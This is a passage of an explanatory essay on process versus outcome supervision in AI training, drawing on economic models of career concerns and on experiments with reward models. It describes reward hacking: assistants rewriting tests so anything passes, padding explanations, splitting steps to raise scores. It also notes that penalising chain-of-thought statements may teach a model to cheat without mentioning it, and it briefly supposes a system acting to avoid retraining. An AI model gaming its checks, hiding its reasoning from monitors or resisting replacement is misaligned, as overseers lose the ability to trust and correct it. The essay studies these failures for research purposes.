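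Adjusting the published rates for patients' illnesses would help, but only for illnesses that appear in the records. A surgeon who examines two patients with identical records may notice that one is much frailer, and he can refuse that one. Unlike Prat's fund manager, who discards his private signal, the surgeon uses what he noticed to improve his score at the patient's expense.

The surgeon also resembles the adviser who never proposes a risky project, because a patient he refuses cannot add to his death rate. But the mix of surgical patients can change even when surgeons aren't protecting their reputations. Referring doctors may have sent the sickest patients elsewhere, and some of those patients may have been better off without an operation. To tell whether selection did harm, researchers would have to follow everyone with the disease, including the people no surgeon agreed to treat.

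## What carries over from human experts to trained AI systems

Fund managers and heart surgeons adjust their decisions because they care what other people think of them. An AI system in training may learn to choose what its grader expects without caring about anything. Prat's model therefore only partly applies to AI training, and a developer has options that the principal in the model lacks.

### A score in place of a reputation

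In Prat's model, the agent's payoff is the principal's belief that the agent is able. The nearest counterpart in training is the score from a grader, either a person or another model. The private signal becomes whatever the system can work out and the grader cannot. For example, a coding assistant that has processed an entire program may have found a fault in a file the grader has never opened. This information is less private than a fund manager's, because the grader could find it too with more time or better tools.

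Suppose the assistant's information favours an unusual repair, and it initially chooses it half the time and a standard repair the other half. The grader lacks this information and scores the unusual repair 0.3 and the standard one 0.7. If each round of training multiplies the odds of each option by e raised to the power of its score, the odds of the unusual repair fall by about a third per round, since e^(0.3 − 0.7) is about 0.67. After ten rounds, the assistant chooses it less than 2% of the time. This pressure to conform comes entirely from optimising the score and doesn't require the assistant to have ambition or an opinion about the grader.

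Under this rule, even a tiny difference in scores is enough. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 would have the same effect after 200 rounds. Prat's expert, by contrast, stays honest if one signal realisation is only slightly more flattering than the other, because he also fears failure. Developers can restore some tolerance for small differences by penalising departures from the original system. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) analyses a version in which the final odds are the original odds multiplied by e^(difference in score / β), where a larger β means a stronger penalty. If β is 0.1, a difference of 0.4 still lowers the probability of the unusual repair from 50% to below 2%, but a difference of 0.02 lowers it only to 45%.

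The agent's hidden ability has no clear counterpart in a trained AI system. A grader scores a step or an answer without trying to infer whether the system is a good or bad type. Prat's condition (4), which depends on how much each signal realisation reveals about ability, therefore doesn't apply directly. The key factor is instead whether the grader ranks the options differently from someone with the system's information. Prendergast's yes-men are a closer match, because a worker whose pay depends on agreeing with his supervisor will conform whatever she thinks of his ability. But the worker has to guess her opinion, whereas a system can learn a grader's preferences from thousands of scores.

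In Prat's model, when every manager buys technology, the principal stops treating the purchase as a sign of ability. A process reward model that stays fixed during training doesn't adjust in this way, so it gives the standard repair a score of 0.7 however often the system chooses it.

Hidden ability matters more when someone is deciding whether to rely on a finished system. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user can delegate a task to an AI agent whose honesty and ability she doesn't know. The agent earns a payment whenever she delegates, whatever the result, so only concern for its reputation restrains it. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) applies a model of speakers with reputations to training in which evaluators compare chatbots. In much of the earlier work it draws on, speakers slant their reports toward what the listener already believes. The paper offers a theory of sycophantic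 hallucinations, false answers that suit the user's opinions. Models like these may describe products that compete for users, but training can produce conformism without such competition.

### Reading a step without rewarding it

A human expert with career concerns cannot separate observation from reward, because anything the investor sees can change her opinion of him. But a developer can store and read a coding assistant's chain of thought and still base the training score only on whether the program works. Training then doesn't directly push the assistant to write a chain of thought that pleases the developer.

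The largest difference between the two settings is that Prat's principal gives up information when she chooses not to observe the agent's action, while a developer can read a model's steps without scoring them and still have the information.

She is also better able to make a commitment, like Holmstrom's principal, because a scoring rule is software that she writes before training starts. Later, though, she will be tempted to penalise what the assistant writes in its chain of thought. Suppose she reads there that it is going to rewrite the tests so that its program passes. If she penalises such statements in the next round of training, they will probably become rarer. But the assistant could avoid the penalty either by leaving the tests alone or by rewriting them without mentioning it, and the chain of thought might no longer show her which it had learned to do.

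Reading a model's reasoning can affect training in less obvious ways than scoring it. A developer who trains eight versions of a system and releases the one with the most reassuring chain of thought has selected for reassuring reasoning, though only weakly. Picking one version out of eight is equivalent to making three yes-or-no choices, while training on step scores can involve millions of scores. The selection becomes stronger if she also changes her training method every time she dislikes what she reads. Rewarding a certain kind of answer may also alter the reasoning, since the same network usually writes both. Developers' rules on reading a model's reasoning therefore need to cover more than the scoring formula.

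The difference between observing a system's reasoning and rewarding it would also shrink if the system could detect that developers read its reasoning and if it acted to avoid being retrained or replaced. Such a system would have something close to career concerns, even if developers left its reasoning steps out of the score.

### Three sources of step scores

When a developer does score steps, the effect depends on where the scores come from. An overseer can judge how useful a step looks before anyone has seen a result, which is called *approval feedback*. Alternatively, a program can have the system finish the solution many times from that step and count how often the final answer is right. A checker can also test whether the step itself is correct, for example by redoing a calculation. These methods can give very different scores to the same step:

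| Source of the score | Striking out the sixes in 16/64 | A sound step whose reasons the grader can't follow | Rewriting the tests so that anything passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval | Low, if she notices the error | Low | Low, if she notices |
| Success rate of continuations | High | High, if the system can finish the solution from there | High |
| Check of correctness | Low | High | Low, unless the check relies on the same tests |

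Only approval leaves consequences out. The success rate of continuations depends on final results, and a correctness check depends on a smaller result, whether the step came out right. A checker who cannot verify the step and marks it by how convincing it looks is giving approval. Training on approval alone resembles the case in Prat's Proposition 4 where the principal never sees consequences and any chance of her seeing the action rules out honest play.

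A training method can leave out consequences deliberately. In *MONA*, a method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the overseer's approval of a step must not depend on what happened after it, which rules out scores based on continuations. This is meant to prevent a system from learning harmful multi-step plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the system will also fail to learn some good plans for the same reason.

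Continuations are popular because they save labour. *StepWiser* (2025) describes human labelling of every step as generally infeasible for larger and more varied sets of problems. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) describes a common rule that counts a step as correct if the system reaches a valid solution from it within a fixed number of tries. But *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that a later step may repair an earlier mistake. The rule then counts the mistake as correct. A system that recovers from a mistake only one time in ten will still recover at least once in eight tries 57% of the time. To address this, the paper compares the success rate after a step with the rate at the start, and uses human labels to set the pass mark.

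The opposite error is more relevant to conformism. A sound but unusual step gets a low score if the system can't yet finish the solution from it. Jia and colleagues prove that training on raw success rates can therefore teach a system the wrong choice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a coding assistant can patch a faulty module, which works 60% of the time whatever it does next, or rewrite it, which always works if the next step is right. So far, the assistant gets that next step right only one time in ten. Adding up the success rates after each of the two steps gives

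- patch: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- rewrite, with the right next step: 0.1 + 1 = 1.1

so training on these totals favours the patch, although the rewrite can always succeed.

Jia and colleagues also prove that scoring each step by the *change* in the success rate avoids this problem. If the assistant has so far tried both repairs equally often, its success rate at the start is 0.35. The scores are then

- patch: 0.25 + 0 = 0.25
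- rewrite, with the right next step: −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65

and the rewrite wins. On average, the changes add up to the final success rate minus the starting rate, so the most successful approach has the highest total. But if the final check accepts programs that pass by cheating, the step scores will reward the cheating too.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared scorers trained on continuations, on another model's verdicts and on human labels. The scorer trained on continuations was best at choosing among eight solutions to a problem, and the one trained on human labels was worst. The ranking reversed on a benchmark for finding faulty steps, even though the human labels were the smallest dataset. This makes sense if continuations mainly measure whether a solution will reach the right answer, while human labels measure whether its steps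 are sound.

### A worked example

The following example is invented and does not come from any of the papers. A system must choose between a standard step A and an unusual step B, and exactly one of them is right. The grader thinks A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, which is reasonable given what she knows, and her approval of each step equals that probability. The system has a private signal that points to the right step 80% of the time. When it points to B, the probability that B is right is

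(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

A system scored only on approval learns to choose A every time and is right 70% of the time, while one scored only on results learns to follow its signal and is right 80% of the time.

A developer might hope to get the benefits of both by using the reward

(1 − λ) · approval + λ · result,

where the result is 1 if the step passes a final check and 0 if it fails, and λ is the weight on results. When the signal points to B, choosing B earns more than choosing A if

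0.3(1 − λ) + 0.63λ > 0.7(1 − λ) + 0.37λ,

which means λ > 0.60. Giving approval and results equal weight would therefore achieve nothing, because the system would still choose A every time.

Now add an exploit, such as rewriting the tests, that passes the result check 95% of the time without doing the task. The grader recognises it as bad and gives it an approval of 0.05. When the signal points to B, the options are:

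| Option | Approval | Chance of passing the result check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Exploit | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The exploit earns more than A if λ is above 0.53, and more than B if λ is above 0.44. B earns more than A only if λ is above 0.60, where the exploit earns more than either, so the system never chooses B and switches directly from conforming to cheating as the weight on results rises.

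When λ is just above 0.53, the system cheats only if its signal points to B. If the signal points to A, answering A passes 90% of the time and has the grader's approval, so the exploit isn't worth using until λ exceeds 0.93. Overall, the share of answers that pass the check jumps from 70% to 92% while the share that are right falls to 56%, so the developer might mistake the change for progress.

A better rule rejects any step with very low approval, say below 0.1, and rewards the rest by results alone. This rules out the exploit but still allows B, so the system follows its signal and is right 80% of the time. The grader can still block steps she strongly objects to, but her milder doubts about unfamiliar steps don't affect the reward.

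This works only if the grader recognises the exploit. If it were disguised well enough to earn an approval of 0.3, no cut-off would separate it from B. The rule also fails if a good step looks as bad to the grader as an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues recall a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who rejected apparent blunders would have rejected it.

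One problem with the weighted reward is that it adds the scores, so a high pass rate can make up for almost any disapproval. Multiplying them can work better. If the reward is the result times the square root of approval, B earns 0.35 on average, A 0.31 and the exploit 0.21. But if the reward is the result times approval itself, A again earns the most. Rejecting steps outright is less sensitive to the exact setting, because any cut-off between 0.05 and 0.3 selects B.

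*VeriGate* (2026) combines the two kinds of score the other way round, using a check of the answer to control how step scores enter training. It argues that rewards for results are hard to hack if the check is trustworthy, but don't directly show which steps helped. Process reward models do show this, but they may be biased and open to hacking. With a trustworthy check, the exploit in the example would disappear, and the developer could reward results alone.

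### How much results alone can teach

A common reason for scoring steps is that a single result seems to contain too little information about which of many steps produced it. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this matters less than it appears to. They consider a developer who has n solutions from an earlier system, each with only a total score. She finds step scores that add up to those totals as closely as possible, then uses them to train a new system. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in her estimate of any new system's average score is at most a constant times

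H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, also called the *horizon*, and |R| is the number of scoring functions she considers. C measures how well the old solutions cover what the new system would do.

Step scores that add up to the right totals can't be badly wrong, even though an error in one step can cancel an error in another. Suppose a solution consists of step a or a′ followed by step b or b′, and the totals are 0.9 for a and b, 0.6 for a and b′, 0.6 for a′ and b, and 0.3 for a′ and b′. Replacing a with a′ lowers the total by 0.3 whichever step follows, so the developer can infer from the totals how much better a is. She could still score both first steps too high and both second steps too low by the same amount, or the reverse, but this wouldn't affect which solution she preferred. The proof applies similar reasoning to longer tasks, where many solutions pass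 through the same situations.

C is the largest ratio of how often the new system would reach a given situation and take a given step there to how often the old one did. If the new system takes a step 80% of the time where the old one took it 10% of the time, the ratio is 8. If the same is true at each of ten steps, the ratio for one complete solution can be 8¹⁰, over a billion. Jia and colleagues show that the amount of data outcome supervision needs depends on C, whereas the usual view was that it depends on the larger ratio for complete solutions. Outcome supervision is therefore statistically no harder than process supervision, except that it may need more data by a factor of some power of the number of steps.

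This advantage can disappear for language models. If the model writes one word at a time and the "situation" is all the text so far, two solutions that have diverged can never reach the same situation. The smaller ratio then becomes essentially as large as the other, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in discussing a popular method for training language models on preferences.

Their main theorem also assumes that the true scoring function is among those the developer considers, that she works from a fixed set of solutions, and that the total score is the sum of the step scores. Under similar assumptions, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that the number of solutions needed for a task of H steps grows with H⁴ if only totals are available and with H³ if every step has a score. Ignoring constants, a twenty-step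 task needs roughly twenty times as many solutions when only totals are available.

The number of solutions needed can be far higher if a solution succeeds only when every step is right, as in a mathematical proof. Suppose each of twenty steps offers two choices, one of them right, and the old system chose at random. Only about one solution in a million succeeds, and a failure gives almost no information about which steps were wrong. Ren and Xie's bound implies that no method can guarantee good results on every task of this kind with fewer than about 260,000 solutions, and that number doubles with each extra step. This is a worst case. A system that already gets each step right 90% of the time would get all twenty right in 12% of its attempts, so it would have plenty of successes to learn from.

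Language models often generate new solutions during training instead of learning from a fixed set. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that feedback on results alone can still be enough in that setting if a condition similar to coverage holds. But they also construct a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the scoring function, even though scoring each step would make the task easy.

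All these theorems compare true step scores with true totals. They don't model a grader who undervalues a step because she doesn't understand it, so they concern how much data a developer needs, not whether a system will conform. They weaken the case for scoring steps when results are quick and reliable, but they don't address Ought's arguments that results may come too late and that systems may game them. More data also can't correct a grader's mistaken preference. In the worked example, a system trained on approval alone would be right 70% of the time no matter how many steps the grader scored.

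## Training experiments that score reasoning steps or final answers

In the worked example, the grader undervalues a good step because she lacks the system's information. Real graders make many kinds of mistakes, and only experiments can show which ones affect what a system learns. Most of these experiments use math problems, where a program can check the answer while a person or another model judges the steps.

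### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They measured wrong answers (final-answer error) separately from mistakes in the written reasoning (trace error). For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes makes a trace error but no final-answer error.

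Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on results was enough to get the answers right, and it required fewer labels. Getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a close substitute for it. They generally recommend outcome-based feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process-based feedback otherwise. They also point out that a correct answer may be of little use by itself, since someone who asks a system a factual question can hardly rely on the answer without seeing its sources.

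In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems from a collection called MATH. They trained a process reward model on 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. They report that, with this model's help, their system solved 78% of a representative sample of the MATH test problems.

They also ran a smaller, more controlled comparison, in which their large process reward model replaced the human graders. They trained new reward models on identical sets of solutions, with up to 200 solutions per problem. Some were trained on the large model's labels for each step, some on its label for the whole solution, and some on a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Training on the large model's whole-solution labels also worked better than training on answer checks, which accept solutions that reach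 the right answer by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues think MATH probably exaggerates this weakness of answer checks.

This experiment used step scores only to rank finished solutions and choose which one to submit. The system that wrote the solutions did not train on those scores, so it could not learn to write what the grader would score highly. Similarly, an investor might be good at judging memos that fund managers wrote for their own use, but the managers might write them differently once she started paying for them. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, adds that it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

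### When step scores become the reward

Most of the later experiments use the same basic training method. The system attempts each problem several times, and training compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the system learns nothing from that problem. With an answer check, a system that solves a problem with probability p will get identical scores on all G attempts with probability

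p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is about 85%. Step scores could help in this case, since some failed attempts contain better reasoning than others.

*VeriGate* uses step scores only when every answer in a group of attempts is wrong. If the group includes both right and wrong answers, the answer check alone determines the reward. At the start of training, the smaller of its two models, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), failed every attempt at 46% of the problems in MATH and 83% of those in a harder set. The table shows how often that model answered correctly after training. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH-500 is a sample of MATH, and AMC is an American competition.

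| What earned the reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Step scores multiplied together | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Correct answers, or step scores if every attempt failed | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

Training on step scores alone taught the system to write long, neatly numbered solutions that contained basic errors. On a set of especially hard problems, its solutions received an average score of 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but 0.03 from a second process reward model. Under the combined method, the two averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Both systems answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so the higher score from the training reward model did not reflect greater success.

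The damage was much smaller in a system with 7 billion parameters, which answered 61.0% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after training on step scores and 61.7% after training on answers. The benefit of the combined method was also modest at that size, averaging 1.6 percentage points across six tests. *VeriGate* reports an average improvement of about 12% because it averages the relative gains on those tests. The largest relative gain, 50%, comes from a success rate of 10% instead of 6.7% on a competition with 30 problems, a difference of one problem.

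In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) got better results than training on correct answers, using a grader that was not given those answers. They had a language model check every step of many solutions 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. They then trained a smaller model on these verdicts to explain whether each step was right and then judge the whole solution. They used that judgement to reward a third model, the solver. Across six mathematics tests, the solver averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for one trained on whether its answers were correct. On two of the tests, the advantage is again one problem in 30.

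The reward in this experiment was a single verdict on the whole solution. The grader's judgements of individual steps were not directly part of the reward, but checking the steps seems to have made the verdict better. Rahman and colleagues trained another grader of the same size on the same data to give a verdict without discussing the steps. On three of the tests, the solver trained with this second grader averaged 33.5%, compared with 41.1% for the solver trained with the step-checking grader and 38% for the one trained on correct answers.

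### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman and colleagues also tried adding the step judgements to the reward. In one design, a solution with n steps, k of them correct in the grader's view, earned

0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Suppose a failed solution has four correct steps and one wrong one. It earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the solver breaks the four correct steps into nineteen trivial ones, the same failed solution earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. Solvers did learn to split simple operations into many steps, and this design produced the worst results of those that Rahman and colleagues compared.

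Another design divided the score for each step by the number of steps. Solvers then put the entire solution into one step, so a single favourable judgement earned the full reward. Without format rules, some solvers added an unrelated problem they had already solved. The grader assessed the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero.

One design that used step judgements averaged 44.0% on the three tests, compared with 41.1% for training on the overall verdict. It reinforced only the correct steps of successful solutions and discouraged only the incorrect steps of failed ones. The verdict therefore still determined whether a solution deserved credit, and the step judgements only determined which parts received it. Solvers split their steps under this design too when there was no penalty for it.

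Splitting a step is reward hacking rather than conformism. The solver raises its score by presenting the same mathematics differently, not by giving up a good method for the one the grader expected.

### Diligence without a finished job

Step scores can also encourage good habits so strongly that the habits interfere with the work. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an AI agent to edit film trailers. Its tasks were to choose shots, order them, trim them to length, and add sound and transitions. Another model scored each turn (one round of reasoning and tool use) after seeing what the tools returned. The finished work received a separate score, based on comparison with the real trailer, a different model's judgement, or both.

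Zhao and colleagues compared three rewards. The first depended only on the finished work. The second also included the scores for turns, at a fixed weight throughout the 50 rounds of training. The third began like the second, but its weight on those scores was reduced to zero between rounds 20 and 30. In the table, a run is one attempt at a task, and scores for finished work range from 0 to 1. The score of 0.46 for ordering shots was calculated from the overall score.

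| | Finished work only | Fixed weight on turns | Weight phased out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs cut off by a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Tool calls per run | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Video frames viewed per run | 84 | 144 | 130 |
| Score for choosing shots | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Score for ordering shots | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Score for trimming | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Score for sound and transitions | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
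| Overall score | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the agent looked at more of the film, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often. A supervisor watching a single turn would probably approve of this. But the agent kept gathering evidence until it ran out of time or space, and often delivered nothing. Late in training, its scores for individual turns were still rising while its scores for finished work fell. Its shot selection was about as good as selecting every shot, which would score 0.478.

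The forecasters whom Chang and colleagues scored on process were also more diligent but less accurate. In both cases the practices were useful in moderation. The trailer agent had less reason to stop, because each extra turn was another chance to do something the grader rewarded.

Scoring turns did help with the longest task, which was adding sound and transitions, even when the weight stayed fixed. The grader rated 36% of the untrained agent's turns in that task as harmful and only 17% as helpful, compared with about 9% to 12% harmful in the other three tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scoring turns may help more when a run contains many good and many bad turns, because a score for the finished work credits them all equally.

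Phasing out the weight kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the harm. But Zhao and colleagues chose when to phase it out after seeing where training with a fixed weight went wrong. A developer with a new task wouldn't know the right time in advance, though she could watch for runs that fail to finish.

### Graders with known flaws

The trailer experiment had no exact measure of how good each turn was. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true quality of an explanation. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. The model has to give the decision and the features that account for it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, a program can work out exactly which features determine each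 decision.

The true score depends on precision P, the share of cited features that matter, and recall R, the share of the necessary features that the model cites. Apart from small penalties for excessive length and wrong decisions, it is

2PR / (P + R).

If three features determine a decision and the model cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it cites eight features, including those three, P is 3/8 and R is 1, so it scores 6/11, or about 0.55.

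Arunkumar and colleagues then introduced seven kinds of flaw into the grader and trained the same model under each of them for 150 steps. They kept calculating the true score, which started at 0.731, but did not use it for training except in the runs with no flaw:

| Flaw in the grader | Effect on the model | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Learned to cite the right features | 0.838 and 0.905 |
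| Checked only the decision | Soon had almost nothing to learn from | 0.714 |
| Rewarded any set of features sufficient to fix the decision | Padded its explanations | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Rewarded recall but not precision | Padded its explanations | 0.692 |
| Misread each feature at random 5% of the time | Learned slightly less | 0.821 |
| Misread each feature at random 15% of the time | Got worse | 0.678 and 0.648 |
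| Could not distinguish some related features | Little harm | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Used an outdated set of rules with one missing | Little harm | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Used a language model to read the explanation | Little harm | 0.865 |

Padding worked because some graders ignored irrelevant features, and a model that cites nearly everything is almost certain to include what matters. In one of these runs, the flawed grader gave the model an average of 0.940 on new cases, while its true score was 0.667. The same model continued to pad when Arunkumar and colleagues tested it on real access policies. Its overall score was the highest of any model they tested there, because citing almost every feature happens to score well on those policies, and only its low precision revealed the problem.

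Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. The model almost always made the right decision from the start, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all its attempts earned the same reward and it learned nothing. The aim was to improve the model's reasons, and the decision contained no information about them, so this failure doesn't show that feedback on results is ineffective in general. Uesato and colleagues would also have expected such feedback to do little to reduce trace error.

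Much of this was predictable before training. Arunkumar and colleagues showed each grader pairs of explanations and measured how often it preferred the worse one. The grader that checked only decisions did so about half the time, no better than chance, and the one that rewarded sufficient features did so 21% of the time. Such mistakes generally did more damage when the grader tended to score explanations too high than when it scored them too low. Training can push the model toward explanations that the grader overrates, whereas unfairly low scores mostly weaken the training signal.

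This difference reappeared when they repeated the experiment with other software and models, but the drop in the true score was smaller. Rewarding sufficient features lowered that score by 0.218 relative to the exact grader in the original comparison, and by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later runs. The models also had only about 4 billion parameters, so the experiment is better evidence about which flaws a model can exploit than about how much a developer would lose.

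Conformism would require a grader that consistently gives low scores to one kind of correct explanation. The closest case is the grader with outdated rules, which marks down reasons that depend on the missing rule. It did little harm on average, although it scored explanations far below their true quality. Training compares attempts with one another, so a grader that is equally harsh to all of them does no damage. But the average might hide harm in the cases that depend on the missing rule. In Arunkumar and colleagues' examples, a missing rule changes 2% to 10% of decisions, and the model could have learned the wrong reasons for those.

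### Shortcuts that fail

A supervisor who sees only results also cannot distinguish a failed attempt to cheat from an honest failure. Suppose a coding assistant rewrites one test so that anything passes, but its program still fails another. The result does not show that the assistant tried to cheat.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some detectors to recognise any attempted shortcut in a set of coding tasks and others to recognise only shortcuts that had succeeded. They measured how reliably each detector ranked attempted shortcuts above honest work on the same problem, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the system could edit the tests, detectors trained on attempts scored about 0.95 to 0.998, and those trained on successes scored 0.13 to 0.65.

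Many detectors in the second group rated attempted shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. This makes sense because most attempts failed, and failed shortcuts were labeled innocent in their training data. The gap was smaller when the system could not edit the tests.

This is a good reason to observe actions as well as consequences. In Prat's terms, observing actions mainly improves sorting here, since a failed shortcut shows what the system tends to do even when the shortcut does no harm.

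### Do graders mark down unusual steps?

There is little evidence on conformism itself. To show it fairly directly, experiments would have to find that a process reward model scores correct but unusual steps lower than correct standard ones, and that a solver trained on those scores uses a narrower range of correct methods than one trained on final answers. None of the experiments above measured either effect.

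*VeriGate* compared a process reward model's scores for correct and incorrect solutions on problems of different difficulty. The model separated the two reasonably well on MATH-500, but on two harder problem sets it gave low scores to many solutions with correct answers. Training on these scores would discourage some solutions that reach the correct answer, whatever the reason for the low scores.

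The low scores may reflect the length of the solutions rather than unusual methods, because *VeriGate* multiplied the scores of the steps together. Five steps with a score of 0.95 each give a product of 0.77, while twenty give 0.36. Some solutions may also have reached the right answer by faulty reasoning and deserved their low scores. Or the problems may have been too hard for the process reward model to judge. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that such models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Unusual methods are probably more common in harder problems, so these explanations are difficult to separate.

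*ScalePRM* suggests two ways a grader could become biased against unusual steps. When Rahman and colleagues showed the checking model the correct answer, it sometimes marked sound steps as wrong because the solution reached a wrong answer. This would penalize a promising but difficult method more than a routine one. Taking a majority vote among 16 checks avoids that problem, but all 16 come from the same model, so a correct step that it consistently misunderstands would be marked wrong. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves and agreed with the vote on 89% of them, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes fell mostly on unusual steps.

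Rewarding agreement among final answers can narrow the range of solutions a model produces. Rahman and colleagues rewarded each attempt for matching the most common answer among 16 attempts at the same problem. At first this worked about as well as training on correct answers. After 150 training steps, the solver's performance collapsed because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward.

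The result resembles a pooling equilibrium, but the training explicitly rewarded agreement, and no one graded the steps. A process reward model would have a similar effect only to the extent that its scores favour common steps.

Another result from *ScalePRM*, however, is weak evidence that the step-checking grader did not confine its solver to one standard approach. The solver trained on the grader's verdicts outperformed the one trained on correct answers, both on the first attempt and when each had 8 or 16 attempts at every problem. Extra attempts should have helped the grader-trained solver less if it had been confined to one approach. The evidence is weak because a solver can succeed on many problems with a small range of methods, and training on answers may narrow that range too. The reward was also a verdict on the whole solution, so the result provides little evidence about rewarding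 each step.

A more direct test would start with problems that have several valid solutions and use a formal proof checker to confirm which steps are correct. Researchers could then compare the scores for common and rare methods in solutions of similar length. Next, they could train one copy of a solver on step scores and another on answers, and count the different valid methods in a hundred solutions from each. If a rare method appeared in ten correct solutions before training, and still appeared in ten after training on answers but in only two after training on step scores, the step scores probably made the solver conform to common methods. Counting methods instead of steps or words would keep padding from affecting the result.

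Mathematics may also be easy for a grader to judge fairly. The problem states everything the solver needs to know, so a good enough grader can check an unfamiliar step by working through it. The fund manager's investors can't check his research on the shipping company this way, because they haven't read the accounts. An experiment closer to Prat's model would give the solver documents that the grader cannot see, some of which support an answer that looks wrong without them.

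## Training on predicted approval or on observed results

A shopping chatbot has private information when it can read the specifications of three televisions and its customer can't. If she rates its advice before her television arrives, she can reward it only for sounding good, but if she waits until she has the television, her rating can also reflect whether the advice was right. Two teams reached opposite conclusions in 2025 about which kind of rating is safer.

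Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer in their method, MONA, to predict how useful each step will be without letting observed results influence her judgement. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, want evaluators to see simulated results before they give a rating. This is a form of *hindsight feedback*, a score that an evaluator gives after seeing a real or simulated result. Both teams are trying to prevent reward hacking, but they worry about different kinds.

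### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

so a step that earns little by itself can still pay off by making later rewards larger. Under MONA, the system learns to maximise

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

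where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training is myopic because no later reward counts in a step's favour. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only where the overseer sees the point of each step.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that none would earn alone. Suppose a coding assistant writes its own tests and then a program to pass them. In this invented example, correct tests earn 0.1 whether they are thorough or easy, and the program then earns 0.8 if the tests were thorough and 1 if they were easy. Ordinary training is based on the total reward, which is 0.9 with thorough tests and 1.1 with easy ones, so the assistant learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn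 0.1, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the easy ones.

Farquhar and colleagues turn this into a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. If action i leads to situation sᵢ and T is the last step, an ordinary agent choosing action i has a control incentive over every situation from sᵢ to s_T and every reward from rᵢ to r_T. A MONA agent has one only over sᵢ and the two parts of its reward for that step. The proof is short because a MONA agent's objective doesn't include later rewards.

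The theorem also shows what MONA leaves unsolved. The agent can still gain by influencing the approval itself, for example by making a bad step sound good. This is *single-step* reward hacking, and Farquhar and colleagues say they would need other methods to prevent it. They also don't claim that MONA rules out every multi-step hack. A system might happen to take a step that looks good to the overseer and also makes later cheating possible, or it might already have a habit of cheating from earlier training.

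### Easy tests and a blocked camera

One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the coding example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how fully they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed, with a penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same scores for both.

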